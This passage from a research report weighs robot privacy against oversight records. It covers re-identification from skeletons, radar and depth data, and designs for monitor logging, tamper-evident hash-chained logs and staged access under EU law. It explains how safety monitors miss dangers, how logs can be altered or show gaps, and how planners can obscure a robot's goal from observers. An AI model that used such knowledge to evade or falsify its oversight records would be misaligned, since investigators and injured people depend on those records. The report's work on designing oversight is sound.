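| Unaltered | 75.4% | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Frame-by-frame method | 44.3% | 69.4% | 88.7% |
| MIRAGE | 10.4% | 43.4% | 83.9% |
| Another person's skeleton | 22.1% | 12.2% | 55.4% |

MIRAGE's output looks nearly anonymous to an attacker who doesn't know it has been altered, but the best of six adaptive attackers named the right person 49.3% of the time. The adaptive test seems fairer for robots, because a maker that ships the altering software in every machine can't expect to keep it secret. Swapping the skeleton protected people far better but lost over a third of the recognisable actions. It also needs the complete clip, so it could not feed a live monitor. MIRAGE runs live, but existing action-recognition software scored only 37.0% on its output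 until Carr and colleagues retrained it.

The averages also hide large differences between people. The unaware attackers were right about the typical person at most 2.2% of the time, but one of them was right about the most exposed person 43.9% of the time. The same two people were the easiest to recognise for seven of the 12 attack programs. Someone with an unusual build or way of moving may get little protection from a method that works well on average.

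Movement data can identify people in groups much larger than forty laboratory volunteers. Carr and colleagues cite a study of virtual-reality users that identified individuals among 55,541 people with 94% accuracy, from 100 seconds of head and hand movements. Those users wore trackers, which measure movement more precisely than a camera across a room.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMGait*, compared several kinds of sensor by recording 1,015 volunteers as they walked a star-shaped route past a fixed set of sensors. They trained recognition software on 300 of the volunteers and tested it on the other 715, so an attacker using it would need only a reference recording of the target. The small search covered two recordings of each person, taken from one direction. The large search added recordings of everyone else from all directions and in different clothes, for a total of up to about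 28,600, of which two showed the right person. The table gives the share of searches in which the top match was correct, using the best software tested for each kind of data.

| Data | Carrying a backpack, small search | Carrying a backpack, large search | Changed clothes, large search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour video | 99.6% | 99.2% | 38.5% |
| Near-infrared video | 99.2% | 97.2% | 54.8% |
| Silhouette from colour video | 98.9% | 94.0% | 47.0% |
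| Laser scanner | 94.9% | 83.9% | 55.6% |
| Depth camera | 93.2% | 72.6% | 42.9% |
| 2D skeleton | 80.9% | 56.1% | 33.7% |
| Event data (simulated) | 64.5% | 28.7% | 5.3% |
| 3D skeleton | 38.2% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| Radar | 26.8% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

Software identified people who had changed clothes more accurately from depth cameras and laser scanners, which many engineers would consider the private option, than from colour video. The colour software probably relies on clothing, while depth and laser data keep the shape of the body. Radar and 3D skeletons gave much worse results, though even radar's 26.8% in the small search is far above the 0.14% expected from guessing. Software estimated the 3D skeletons from ordinary video, which may explain why they revealed less than the skeletons in MIRAGE.

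An attacker may have a different kind of recording from the robot's, such as phone video of the target. Hou and colleagues also tested this case. In the large search, matching laser data against silhouettes from ordinary video succeeded 50.8% of the time with a backpack and 22.5% after a change of clothes. For depth data, the figures were 38.2% and 16.1%.

This is the most realistic of the identification tests here, but it still favours the attacker because everyone walked a set route in full view within about ten metres. A robot vacuum sees mostly shins, and a home robot sees people sitting, turning and half hidden by furniture. *GaitFace* (2026) tested leading gait-recognition models at long range and found that they all generalised poorly, which limits what a passing car could learn about a pedestrian far down the street.

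Sitting and lying down can also reveal a person's identity. In *Beyond Gait*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used radar to record 11 volunteers walking, sitting and lying down in a conference room. From clips of about 1.1 seconds, their software identified the right person 70.2% of the time when given the activity and 68.0% when it had to infer it, compared with 9.1% for guessing. Accuracy was highest for the movement from sitting to lying, at 80.8%, and among the lowest for walking, at 62.5%. The software also used the radar data to identify the activity with 95.7% accuracy, even for people who were not in its training data.

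A test with eleven volunteers repeating scripted movements 50 times is a poor guide to whether radar could pick a stranger out of a city. It is closer to real life for a household, which has even fewer people to tell apart. The robot's maker would also have months of recordings to learn from, though it would need a way to attach a name to each pattern. Radar might therefore protect a visitor's identity quite well but a resident's hardly at all. Earlier radio-based tests are similarly small. *Beyond Sub-6 GHz* (2025), which collected Wi-Fi signals from 20 people, cites a radar system that reached 88.6% accuracy on five people.

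### Heat and event data

There is less evidence about thermal cameras. *Enhancing Thermal MOT* (2024), a paper on tracking pedestrians, says people are much harder to identify in thermal images than in colour ones and gives this as a reason for using thermal cameras, but it did not measure the difference. MMGait's strong infrared results do not contradict this claim, because its infrared camera recorded reflected light just beyond the visible range, not body heat. Xu and Niu (2026), in *BIT*, describe matching people between ordinary and infrared surveillance cameras as an established research task, so switching to infrared may not break the link with daytime footage. None of these studies tested images as coarse as the 32 by 24 pixels that Junca and Junca used to detect falls. Images that small certainly don't show recognisable faces, but they probably still reveal height, build and bedtime.

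Researchers disagree more openly about how much event cameras reveal. *Event-based Solutions for Human-centered Applications* (2025), a review, describes how software that rebuilds images from event data challenged the cameras' reputation for privacy. *Generative Anonymization in Event Streams* (2026) argues that such software recovers images detailed enough to identify people. *EventFace* (2026), on recognising faces with event cameras, reports nearly the opposite. Its researchers ran two reconstruction methods on 200-millisecond stretches of raw data and got faces without the fine proportions and texture needed for reliable identification, a limit they call a "preliminary physical barrier".

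Both findings can be true, because a fifth of a second contains little movement, and a longer recording or a better reconstruction method would probably recover more. Unlike a fixed event camera, a robot also moves, so even the furniture and a sleeping person would produce edges in its data. In MMGait, event data were enough to identify 28.7% of backpack carriers in the large search, but Hou and colleagues had simulated those data from ordinary video. *When Person Re-Identification Meets Event Camera* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 88.6%, using recordings of 1,200 pedestrians made with a real event camera. The software also used colour images, so the figure does not show how much the events alone revealed. The only earlier collection made with a real event camera covered 33 people.

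### What a robot's movements reveal

A robot's behaviour can leak information even if nobody obtains its sensor data. *What does my knowing your plans tell me?* (2018) gives the example of a robot whose plan depends on whether a bedroom is occupied. Someone who knows the plan and sees which way the robot goes can work out whether anyone is in the bedroom. The observer's version of the plan doesn't need to be exact, as long as it matches the real plan in the relevant respects.

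An observer can also infer where a robot is heading without knowing its plan. Suppose a neighbour watching through a window initially thinks the robot is equally likely to be going to the kitchen or the bathroom. If each step is three times as likely for a robot bound for the bathroom as for one bound for the kitchen, then after three steps the odds favour the bathroom by 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2026), in *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation*, argue that this is unavoidable for any machine that steers steadily towards a goal. They design a controller that limits what the observer learns, and analyse when it can do so and still follow its task closely enough.

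Hiding a robot's goal conflicts with safety, because people nearby avoid collisions partly by anticipating where it will go. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution, a planner that makes a path easy to read for some observers and misleading for others, depending on what each can see. In principle, a robot could be predictable to the family in the hallway but not to someone outside the window. The approach seems better suited to the military uses mentioned in the paper than to a narrow hallway, where there may be only one sensible path.

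Encrypted network traffic is an easier target than the view through a window. *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (2023) reports that software distinguished four actions of a robot arm with 97% accuracy from the encrypted messages alone, though a factory robot may have hundreds of actions. *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (2024) found that a Roomba i7's traffic reveals when it is cleaning and when someone uses its phone app or removes its bin. Removing the bin means that a person is at home. Removing detail from the camera images would not prevent any of these inferences.

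Xu and Ayday cite an attack that recovered floor-plan information about the training locations from a navigation policy, the trained program that chooses a robot's moves. A manufacturer that trains on recordings of customers' homes and then deletes the recordings may therefore still hold some of that information in the trained policy.

### When a leak matters

Companies sometimes describe data without images as anonymous. As a general claim this is wrong. Depth and laser data identified most backpack carriers among hundreds of people, and unaltered skeletons identified three-quarters of a small group. Hou and colleagues, who keep no list connecting their volunteers' numbers to names, still apply the same access restrictions to silhouettes and skeletons as to the original video, because these may retain biometric information. (Whether the law treats such data as anonymous is a separate question.)

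Defenders of reduced data reply that a leak harms people only if an attacker can get the data and has something to match it against. The adaptive attacker in MIRAGE needs labelled recordings of all 40 people, and the attacker in the linkability test needs a map of every candidate home. Most thieves have neither, and a thief who already has a map of a home gains little by matching it to another map.

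The reply is strongest for bystanders. Suppose someone searches a car fleet's records of 10,000 passers-by for one woman, using software that finds her but also wrongly matches 1% of the others. The search would return about 100 other people along with her. This problem rarely appears in laboratory tests because the right person is always on the list. But an attacker who already knows that she passed a certain corner at 8:10 has only a few records to check, and could succeed with much less accurate software.

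The reply is weak for people who live with a robot. Their data usually reach the maker attached to an account with a name and address, so the maker doesn't need to recognise anyone's walk to know whose home it is. A jealous spouse with access to the app has known the other residents for years and can recognise them without a reference gallery.

The reply also doesn't cover attacks that need no reference data from the target. Xu and Ayday trained their software to infer room types and private objects on some scenes and tested it on others, so an attacker could train on homes they choose. The radar test showed that software can also recognise the activities of unfamiliar people. A burglar who can tell from the data that a flat contains valuables and that nobody is moving in it doesn't need to know who lives there.

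The lack of a reference may also be temporary. People can't change their limb lengths, so a skeleton log that nobody can match to a person this year becomes identifiable if a clinic, an employer or a games company later leaks recordings of the same people. Coarser data would make that match less reliable, and deleting the log would prevent it.

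## Designs for keeping oversight records with less data

Deleting every log would protect a household from later matching, but nobody could then find out why a robot hurt someone. The table gives a plausible minimum record for the three kinds of oversight described at the start, though laws may require records to be kept longer.

| Use | Minimum record | Who needs it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
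| Stopping danger now | the latest frames and distance readings | the robot, and a remote operator during a session | seconds, or until the session ends |
| Investigating an accident | readings, commands and decisions around the event, the software version, what any operator saw, perhaps a few images | an investigator and the injured person | until the investigation and any claim end |
| Auditing over time | counts of stops, alarms and contacts, with hours of operation and software version | the maker's safety staff and an outside auditor | years |

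An auditor needs to know how many hours the robot worked to judge whether twelve emergency stops in a month is many or few. Investigations are harder to plan for because nobody knows in advance which minutes will matter.

### Checking on the robot and recording in a loop

The simplest design uses on-device processing, meaning the robot analyses its own sensor data, and it stores no images. The camera writes a frame into working memory, the monitor checks it, the robot stops or carries on, and the next frame replaces the old one. The robot might keep a count of alarms. Someone who copied the robot's storage would find no images, but someone who took control of the camera could still watch the live feed. The maker must also ensure that no other software saves frames, as the Hookii mower's software did when navigation failed. After an accident, investigators would have only the alarm count.

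A ring buffer is a recording of fixed length that continually overwrites its oldest part unless a person or a program saves it. Two minutes of video at 2 megabits per second take up only 30 MB.

How much recording to keep depends mainly on how soon somebody will notice a problem. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, report that flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds can be enough for a car because a crash is obvious at once.

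Winfield and colleagues work through a fictional case in which Rose, an elderly woman, falls at home while reaching for a high cupboard. Her robot fails to call for help, and a neighbour finds her some time later. Investigators read the robot's log for the previous 24 hours, which does not record the fall. It shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that linked it to the home's sensors, and that its own sensors were producing errors, almost certainly because a cleaner had been wiping them with disinfectant. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem.

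The robot was still wandering around the flat when the paramedics arrived, so a 30-second recorder would have overwritten everything useful. A day of status data explained the failure, and that data takes up very little space. A robot could therefore keep two buffers, one with a day of readings and decisions and another with two minutes of video. It would then never hold more than two minutes of unsaved video.

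### Saving a clip when something happens

With event-triggered recording, the robot copies footage from its video buffer to protected storage only when a monitor raises an alarm or a sensor detects a collision. It keeps the seconds before and after the event, and the rest of the buffer continues to overwrite itself. How much this reduces stored footage depends on the false alarm rate.

A monitor might judge one 10-second window at a time, wrongly flag 1% of harmless windows and save 30 seconds of video at each alarm. An hour contains 360 windows, so the robot would save 3.6 needless clips an hour, totalling 108 seconds, or 3% of the hour. If real danger comes once in 100 hours, the robot would save about 360 false clips for each true one. The table compares this monitor with one that makes a tenth as many false alarms. All the numbers are illustrative.

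| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Needless clips per hour | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Share of all time saved | 3% | 0.3% |
| Needless clips in a 16-hour day | 58 | 6 |
| Needless video in a 16-hour day | 29 minutes | 3 minutes |
| False clips for each real danger | 360 | 36 |

The better monitor makes a large difference to the household, but 36 of every 37 clips would still show ordinary life. For half the clips to show real danger, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one window in 36,000. Some current models are much worse than either monitor in the table. The Qwen model that Farooq and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 8.3% of safe frames, and a monitor with that rate per window would save about a quarter of all footage.

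The robot could delete each clip after a week unless the householder or an investigator had marked it as real. With the 1% monitor, the robot would still hold more than three hours of video at any time, compared with about 20 minutes with the 0.1% monitor.

Missed dangers are the more serious problem. Suppose the monitor misses one danger in five. Five dangers would occur in 500 hours, and the archive would contain clips of four. The buffer would overwrite the other, so an auditor who reviewed only the archive would conclude that the monitor caught every danger. Raising the alarm threshold reduces needless clips but usually makes the monitor miss more dangers.

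A bump sensor, a sudden jolt, a pressed stop button or a spoken request to save the last two minutes can recover some of these cases, even if the monitor noticed nothing. Rose would not have set off any of these triggers, because she fell without touching the robot and could not call loudly enough for it to hear. Her neighbour could still have saved the day of readings by pressing a button on the robot.

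### Logs without pictures

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor and internal status data. They argued that without one, investigators could not reliably find out why a robot had caused an accident, and the public would be unlikely to trust robots. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), the project that followed built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

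*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presented the draft standard. The recorder is a ring buffer with a fixed number of records. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Besides sensor readings and motor positions, a record can hold a code for the robot's decision and a short reason, for example that it turned left because it detected an obstacle.

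Camera images and sound are optional under the standard, so a maker could comply without recording either. But nearly everything else is optional too, so a log with only times, checksums and the details of the robot and its maker would also comply, though it would be useless to an investigator.

The suggested recording intervals would suit Rose's case better than a collision. The draft has the robot record its movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images about every ten. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres between sensor readings. Recording motion and distance many times a second, and keeping the last few minutes, would fill this gap without any images. At the image size in the draft's example, one picture every ten seconds would add about 2.7 GB a day.

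Winfield, Webb and colleagues tested the idea with volunteers in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024). In the simulated accident, a warehouse worker wearing a motorised frame that strengthens his arms quarrels with his supervisor, who falls. The worker carries on alone, and a box drops on his face. Volunteer investigators interviewed everyone involved and read a log that held 12 readings a second and no images.

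The investigators used the log to explain the second accident with high confidence. Every reading had dropped to zero when Paul fell, so the frame had lost power, as his account of it not responding suggested. The researchers had in fact cut the power deliberately, as part of the script. The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but the sensors on Paul's muscles had failed that day. A few seconds of video would probably have settled the question, but working muscle sensors might have too. The investigators recommended an alarm for failed sensors, which would not record any more data about anyone.

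In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) made a simulated robot arm fail for known reasons and trained software to identify the cause from each sensor's data. When an object slipped from the gripper, software using force readings identified the cause 98.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the best image-based software. When the robot could not find an object, software using images identified the cause 91.0% of the time, and a single frame from before the attempt worked just as well, at 91.2%.

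Force readings and one still picture per attempt would therefore have explained most of these failures. Pathak and Krishna acknowledge that their design partly produced this contrast, because they made objects slip by changing weight, friction and grip strength, which the simulated camera does not show. They also found that the image software scored 99.8% on failures to put an object down, but only 60.5% from new camera angles, because it had learned where the container stood in the picture.

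*ProTracer* (2026) gives a less favourable result for logs without images. Its software diagnoses robot arm failures from video and body sensors. Without the video, the share of failures whose type it named correctly fell from 72.9% to 15.0%. Without the body sensors, the share it timed to within half a second fell from 71.2% to 30.8%. Pathak and Krishna's software had an easier task because the grasp was already known to have failed. Body sensors seem to be good evidence of when something went wrong, and they can explain a slip, but they often do not show what happened to the objects.

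A log can also replace pictures with measurements taken from them. The simulated robot in *Skeptic* (2026) records its joint positions at every step but takes depth images only when it moves its arm or uses its gripper. Software then records, for example, that 20% of the pixels where an object stood now show a surface farther away. This preserves a record of what the robot did to the object and could let the robot discard the image. But the log covers only objects that the robot's program had queried, so a child who walked up to the table would not appear in it.

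A log without pictures can also harm privacy. Maps and skeletons can reveal personal information, and according to *Embodied AI Requires a Privacy-Utility Trade-off* (2026), which proposed the SPINE levels, logged trips to fetch anti-tremor medication could reveal Parkinson's disease. An auditor counting stops does not need the names of objects, so the long-term record could omit them while the one-day buffer kept them.

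### Showing that nobody changed the log

A maker that faces a lawsuit has a reason to alter its own log. The draft standard for the ethical black box gives each record a checksum, which detects accidental damage. But the checksum uses a non-cryptographic formula, so someone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match.

Hash chaining makes alterations to a log easier to detect. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes completely if even one character changes. In a chained log, each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it. Suppose entry 41 records that the robot stopped 0.5 m from a person, and someone changes this to 1.5 m. The fingerprint of entry 41 no longer matches the copy in entry 42. Correcting that copy changes the fingerprint of entry 42, so the copy in entry 43 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

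*Traceable World State* (2026) describes a log of this kind for robots. The software checks the whole existing chain before adding an entry, and a reader's software stops at the first faulty line and reports its line number. Checking the whole chain would become slow as the log grew. A robot that logged an entry every two seconds would write 43,200 a day, and checking the chain before each one would take more than 900 million comparisons.

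In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a more complete system for software agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks with tools such as databases and code editors. The system calculates one fingerprint for each batch of 100 log entries and publishes it on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The fingerprint contains nothing about the events. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions.

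| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and batches | Published fingerprints too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not reveal changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its fingerprint. This would matter for a robot that broke in an accident, since its last entry might be the most important. Only publication protects against a company that shows one log to the regulator and another to the injured person, because each version is consistent on its own.

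The median time to record an event was about 48 microseconds, and each event took 512 bytes of storage. A robot that logged one event a second would need 44 MB a day. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the system was preparing a batch for publication, so a robot should do this work separately from its controls.

Publishing the fingerprints of 100,000 events costs about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain. At one event a second, that is about $2 a day, which is too much for most household robots. Publishing them in batches of 1,000 would cost a tenth as much but leave about 17 minutes of recent entries without a published fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that an ordinary timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties already agree on an auditor.

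The system was tested on computer-generated events, and its speed was measured on 38 events from a real coding agent, but it was never tested on a robot. A robot can lose power halfway through an entry or spend hours without a connection, and these faults would have to be distinguishable from tampering.

A chain cannot show that an event is missing if the software never recorded it. If a robot did not log certain collisions, its maker would still have a valid log. Entries written after an intruder takes control are also untrustworthy, because the intruder can write false ones and chain them correctly.

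### Who opens a record, and how to destroy it

A maker can keep a clip and still make it hard to watch. In a staged system, each step reveals more and needs a better reason:

1. Safety staff see counts and categories of events.
2. After an injury report or a strange count, an investigator can open the readings and decisions for the period concerned.
3. If these leave the cause unclear, a named approver outside the investigator's team can release a single clip.
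4. The system logs who opened the clip, when and why, and the household can read those entries.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a similar sequence for software agents, in which incident reports would contain redacted logs and investigators could request fuller ones. Feng and colleagues also recommend logging each access for embodied AI. Such a log would have recorded who looked at the Roomba images, but it would not have stopped a labeller from photographing the screen.

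The approver's independence matters. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues that people trust a flight recorder because someone other than the airline seals it and controls its opening. A log that the operator runs is like one the crew writes for itself. This is a reason not to make a home robot's maker the only approver. The owner is also a poor choice, since the owner may be misusing the camera, as in the Taiwanese case. But an outside approver may be hard to find. In 2020, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues found no agency to call after an accident with a social robot, apart from general safety regulators that probably lacked the expertise.

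Aviation investigators may use accident evidence to improve safety but not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, which encourages people to speak openly. A similar rule might make families more willing to let a robot save clips. But it would also keep the best evidence from an injured person who needed to sue the maker, so a fair version would probably have to let that person use it.

Encryption can enforce the stages. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, which they derive from a batch key that itself comes from a master key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the others. This protects the household only while the company cooperates in limiting disclosure. If a court orders the company to hand over the batch key, the recipient can read every event in the batch.

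Destroying the key to an encrypted clip can also delete the clip, because nobody can read it without the key, even if copies remain in backups. The clip's fingerprint stays in the chain, so the rest of the log can still be checked. This would help with the problem in the Nest case, where video turned out to be recoverable from the company's systems.

In the system just described, however, destroying the key for one event does not make its clip unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can calculate the event's key again. The company has to destroy the batch key, which also makes the other events in the batch unreadable unless it first encrypts the ones it wants to keep under a new key. Giving each clip an unrelated random key would avoid this but require storing a few more bytes per clip. Destroying a key does not affect copies that someone has already decrypted, and the date and type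 of the event stay readable in the log.

If a deleted entry was as short as "stopped for person", someone could work out what it was by calculating the fingerprints of a few thousand likely phrases and finding the one that matched. Adding a random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint, and destroying that number along with the key, would prevent this.

### The case for logging everything

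Engineers who build robots want much fuller records than any of these designs provide. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026), a dissertation on robots that walk and handle objects, argues for logging all the data from a run, ideally with lossless sensor recordings. In a July 2024 run, the humanoid robot Nadia went through two doors without help and fell after opening the third. The cause could have been a wrong estimate of the door's position, a slipping hand or a late step, and an engineer with only the joint readings might never find out which.

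This argument is persuasive for a laboratory, where runs are short and the people present work on the project. In a home, it would be hard to put into practice even if nobody objected, because two uncompressed colour cameras at 1280 by 720 pixels and 30 frames a second produce about 600 GB an hour.

Investigators also argue that nobody can know in advance which evidence they will need after an accident. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents in which self-driving cars of the same type did similar damage. One car braked unexpectedly and the other misread a stop sign, but a short description would put both accidents in the same category. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete records of the inputs and outputs of each part of the system.

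Dehghantanha and Homayoun write in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) that the evidence closest to a decision, such as the exact input to the AI model, usually disappears when the request ends unless logging was already on. Repeating the situation later may not help, because the model may behave differently or the company may have updated it. Ardebili's *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that saves a software agent's whole run in a sealed form that others can replay. Replaying a robot's run this way would require the pictures it acted on.

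Investigators want the model version, its settings, the random numbers it used and the exact input. The first three reveal little or nothing about the people in the room, so every log should include them. The exact input reveals much more, because for a home robot it is mostly video of the home.

Ezell and colleagues, who want records kept for investigators, propose a default retention period that the company would extend if an investigation opened. Their example is Anthropic's practice of storing its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days. Thirty days of continuous video from one home camera would take about 650 GB and show almost everything the household did in view of it. The argument for full records is much stronger for the two minutes around a collision, and a ring buffer that keeps everything briefly would meet most of that need.

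### Failures that a small log hides

A small log is weakest when the robot has misinterpreted its sensor data. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, and the car began to pull over when it should have stayed still. A log of decisions would contain the wrong classification and a command that looked reasonable given that classification. The raw sensor data would show the mistake, and a collision trigger would have saved that data, provided that recording continued after the first impact.

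A robot or car that saves footage only when an event such as a collision triggers it keeps no record of near misses it failed to detect. Those near misses would be the most useful warnings. Makers could look for them by also saving short clips at random, whether or not the monitor has flagged anything.

Random clips are much better for measuring common errors than for finding rare dangers. Suppose 1,000 household robots each work 16 hours a day and save a random one in 1,000 of their 10-second video windows. Each household would contribute about six clips a day, or one minute of video. If each robot met one danger per 100 hours of work, the fleet would meet 160 a day, and a monitor that missed one in five would miss 32. The random clips would capture one of these missed dangers about once a month. Finding it would mean watching roughly 180,000 clips, or 500 hours of video. But if a tenth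 of the windows included a person, 576 clips a day would show one, enough to measure within days how often the robots fail to notice people.

Saving more clips when the monitor is close to raising an alarm, or when the robot brakes hard, would make the search for rare dangers more efficient. The maker would have to record each clip's chance of being saved and correct for it when estimating rates. This method would still miss dangers that the monitor rated as entirely safe.

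Volunteered footage intrudes less on privacy, at least for the person who offers it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that users of software agents could volunteer diagnostic information in advance or after an incident, and robot owners could likewise volunteer clips. These clips would reveal some dangers that people noticed and the monitor missed. They would give a poor estimate of how common those dangers are, because owners will rarely send in footage of their own carelessness or of a quarrel. A clip may also show a guest who did not agree to share it.

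Makers can use test homes to estimate directly how many dangers a monitor misses. A maker could pay adults to live with robots that record everything, and could stage a known number of dangers with props and actors. If the monitor caught all of 100 staged dangers, its true miss rate for dangers like those would probably be below about 3%. The recordings would need strict protection, since the people in the leaked Roomba images were also employees and paid testers. Staged falls can differ from real ones, and researchers should not put toddlers near hot pans to test a robot. For a danger that nobody thought to stage, an investigator would still depend on someone noticing the harm and saving the buffer before the robot overwrote it.

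## Laws that require recording and laws that limit it

The law limits which of these log designs makers can choose. In the European Union, product-safety law requires makers of some AI-controlled machines to keep records, but data protection law allows anyone who holds records of people to keep only what the purpose requires. American rules vary by state, and South Korea has rules specifically for cameras that move.

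### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include AI that keeps certain regulated products safe and AI for listed uses such as monitoring employees' performance. The records should help people recognise dangerous situations, track the system's performance after sale and monitor it in use.

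Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, the company that puts it on the market, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. People who use AI privately do not count as deployers, so someone who uses a robot privately at home has no duty to keep its logs.

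Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice faults, override it and stop it. The article does not mention storage, and a remote operator with live video and a stop button could do much of this without recorded footage.

The EU AI Act specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing them with a database. Article 12(3) requires those logs to include the times of use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. A camera system searching a station for a suspect must therefore keep any image that produced a match. The Act does not mention keeping images for robots that only detect people in their path.

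### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties. The law firm Cooley, in its summary *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, gives the late arrival of technical standards as the main reason.

| Duty | Earlier start date | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
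| Logs and oversight for listed uses, such as monitoring workers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Logs and oversight for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| The Machinery Regulation's own logging duties | 20 January 2027 | unchanged |

The Omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) sees this as a clear shift of industrial AI towards product-safety law.

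According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a legal explainer, the protection has been moved, not dropped. Part of it may still be lost. The Commission has to carry over the requirements on logging and oversight and the provider's duty in Article 19, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. A factory usually controls the logs of the robots it uses, and the manufacturer has to keep only the logs under its own control. Unless another rule fills the gap, the six-month minimum for keeping logs may apply to nobody who holds them. Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, and the Commission does not have to carry over that duty either. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, makes the more general point that the effect depends on what the Commission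 writes.

A factory can still come directly under the AI Act if it uses the robot's cameras to rate how hard people work. That is one of the Act's listed uses, and the full set of duties applies from 2 December 2027.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It contains two duties to record.

| Record | Retention | Machines |
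|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | five years from the upload | all |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | one year from collection | those with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy |

An "intervention" here seems to mean that someone altered the machine's software or hardware, because a neighbouring clause requires the machine to collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions of that kind. A robot stopping for a passing worker would not count. The five-year log would mostly concern technicians, and it would help show whether a robot was still running its maker's software, which the Unitree intrusions put in doubt.

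The one-year record is closer to an oversight log. It would cover a decision to slow down because the monitor had detected a person. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes the many vision systems that learn during development and never change after sale. If it excludes them, the duty would miss most of the monitors described above. The regulation's annex of machines that need special assessment links self-evolving behaviour to machine learning, which suggests a broader reading.

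Both duties exist "exclusively" to show an authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the safety requirements. On a strict reading, a manufacturer could not use the same records to train its next model, and an employer could not use them to discipline a slow worker. On a looser reading, "exclusively" limits only the recording the law requires, and a company with another lawful reason could collect the same data separately. Data protection law would require that other reason anyway if the data concern identifiable people.

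In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), machine-tool makers and other industry groups asked the Commission to postpone the five-year log requirement. They argued that it was unclear, that the relevant standards would arrive only in late 2026 and that small firms would bear disproportionate costs. The Omnibus did not change the requirement or its date.

The EU probably requires no safety log from many of the robots that film people's bedrooms. The Machinery Regulation does not cover cars, or household appliances that already fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. The Commission's guide to the 2006 directive counted vacuum cleaners as household appliances but not gardening machines. On that approach, the Hookii mower would have to keep the five-year log, but a Roomba would not. It is hard to predict how a humanoid that cleans and cooks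 would be classified, because it does an appliance's work but its dangers resemble those of an industrial machine. An appliance with a radio could still be high-risk under the AI Act, but only if it needed an outside assessment, which most consumer devices avoid by following recognised standards.

### Limits on holding footage

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to records of identifiable people, including the skeletons and maps that attackers could link to a person. The Omnibus states that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from narrow exceptions such as one for detecting bias.

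The GDPR puts most of its duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. The controller must keep the data to a minimum and have one of six legal bases for processing it. For safety footage, the most relevant are consent, a contract with the person filmed, a legal obligation, and legitimate interests. The controller must also build data protection into the system by design and by default, and assess the impact in advance if the processing is likely to put people at high risk. Large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places always requires such an assessment.

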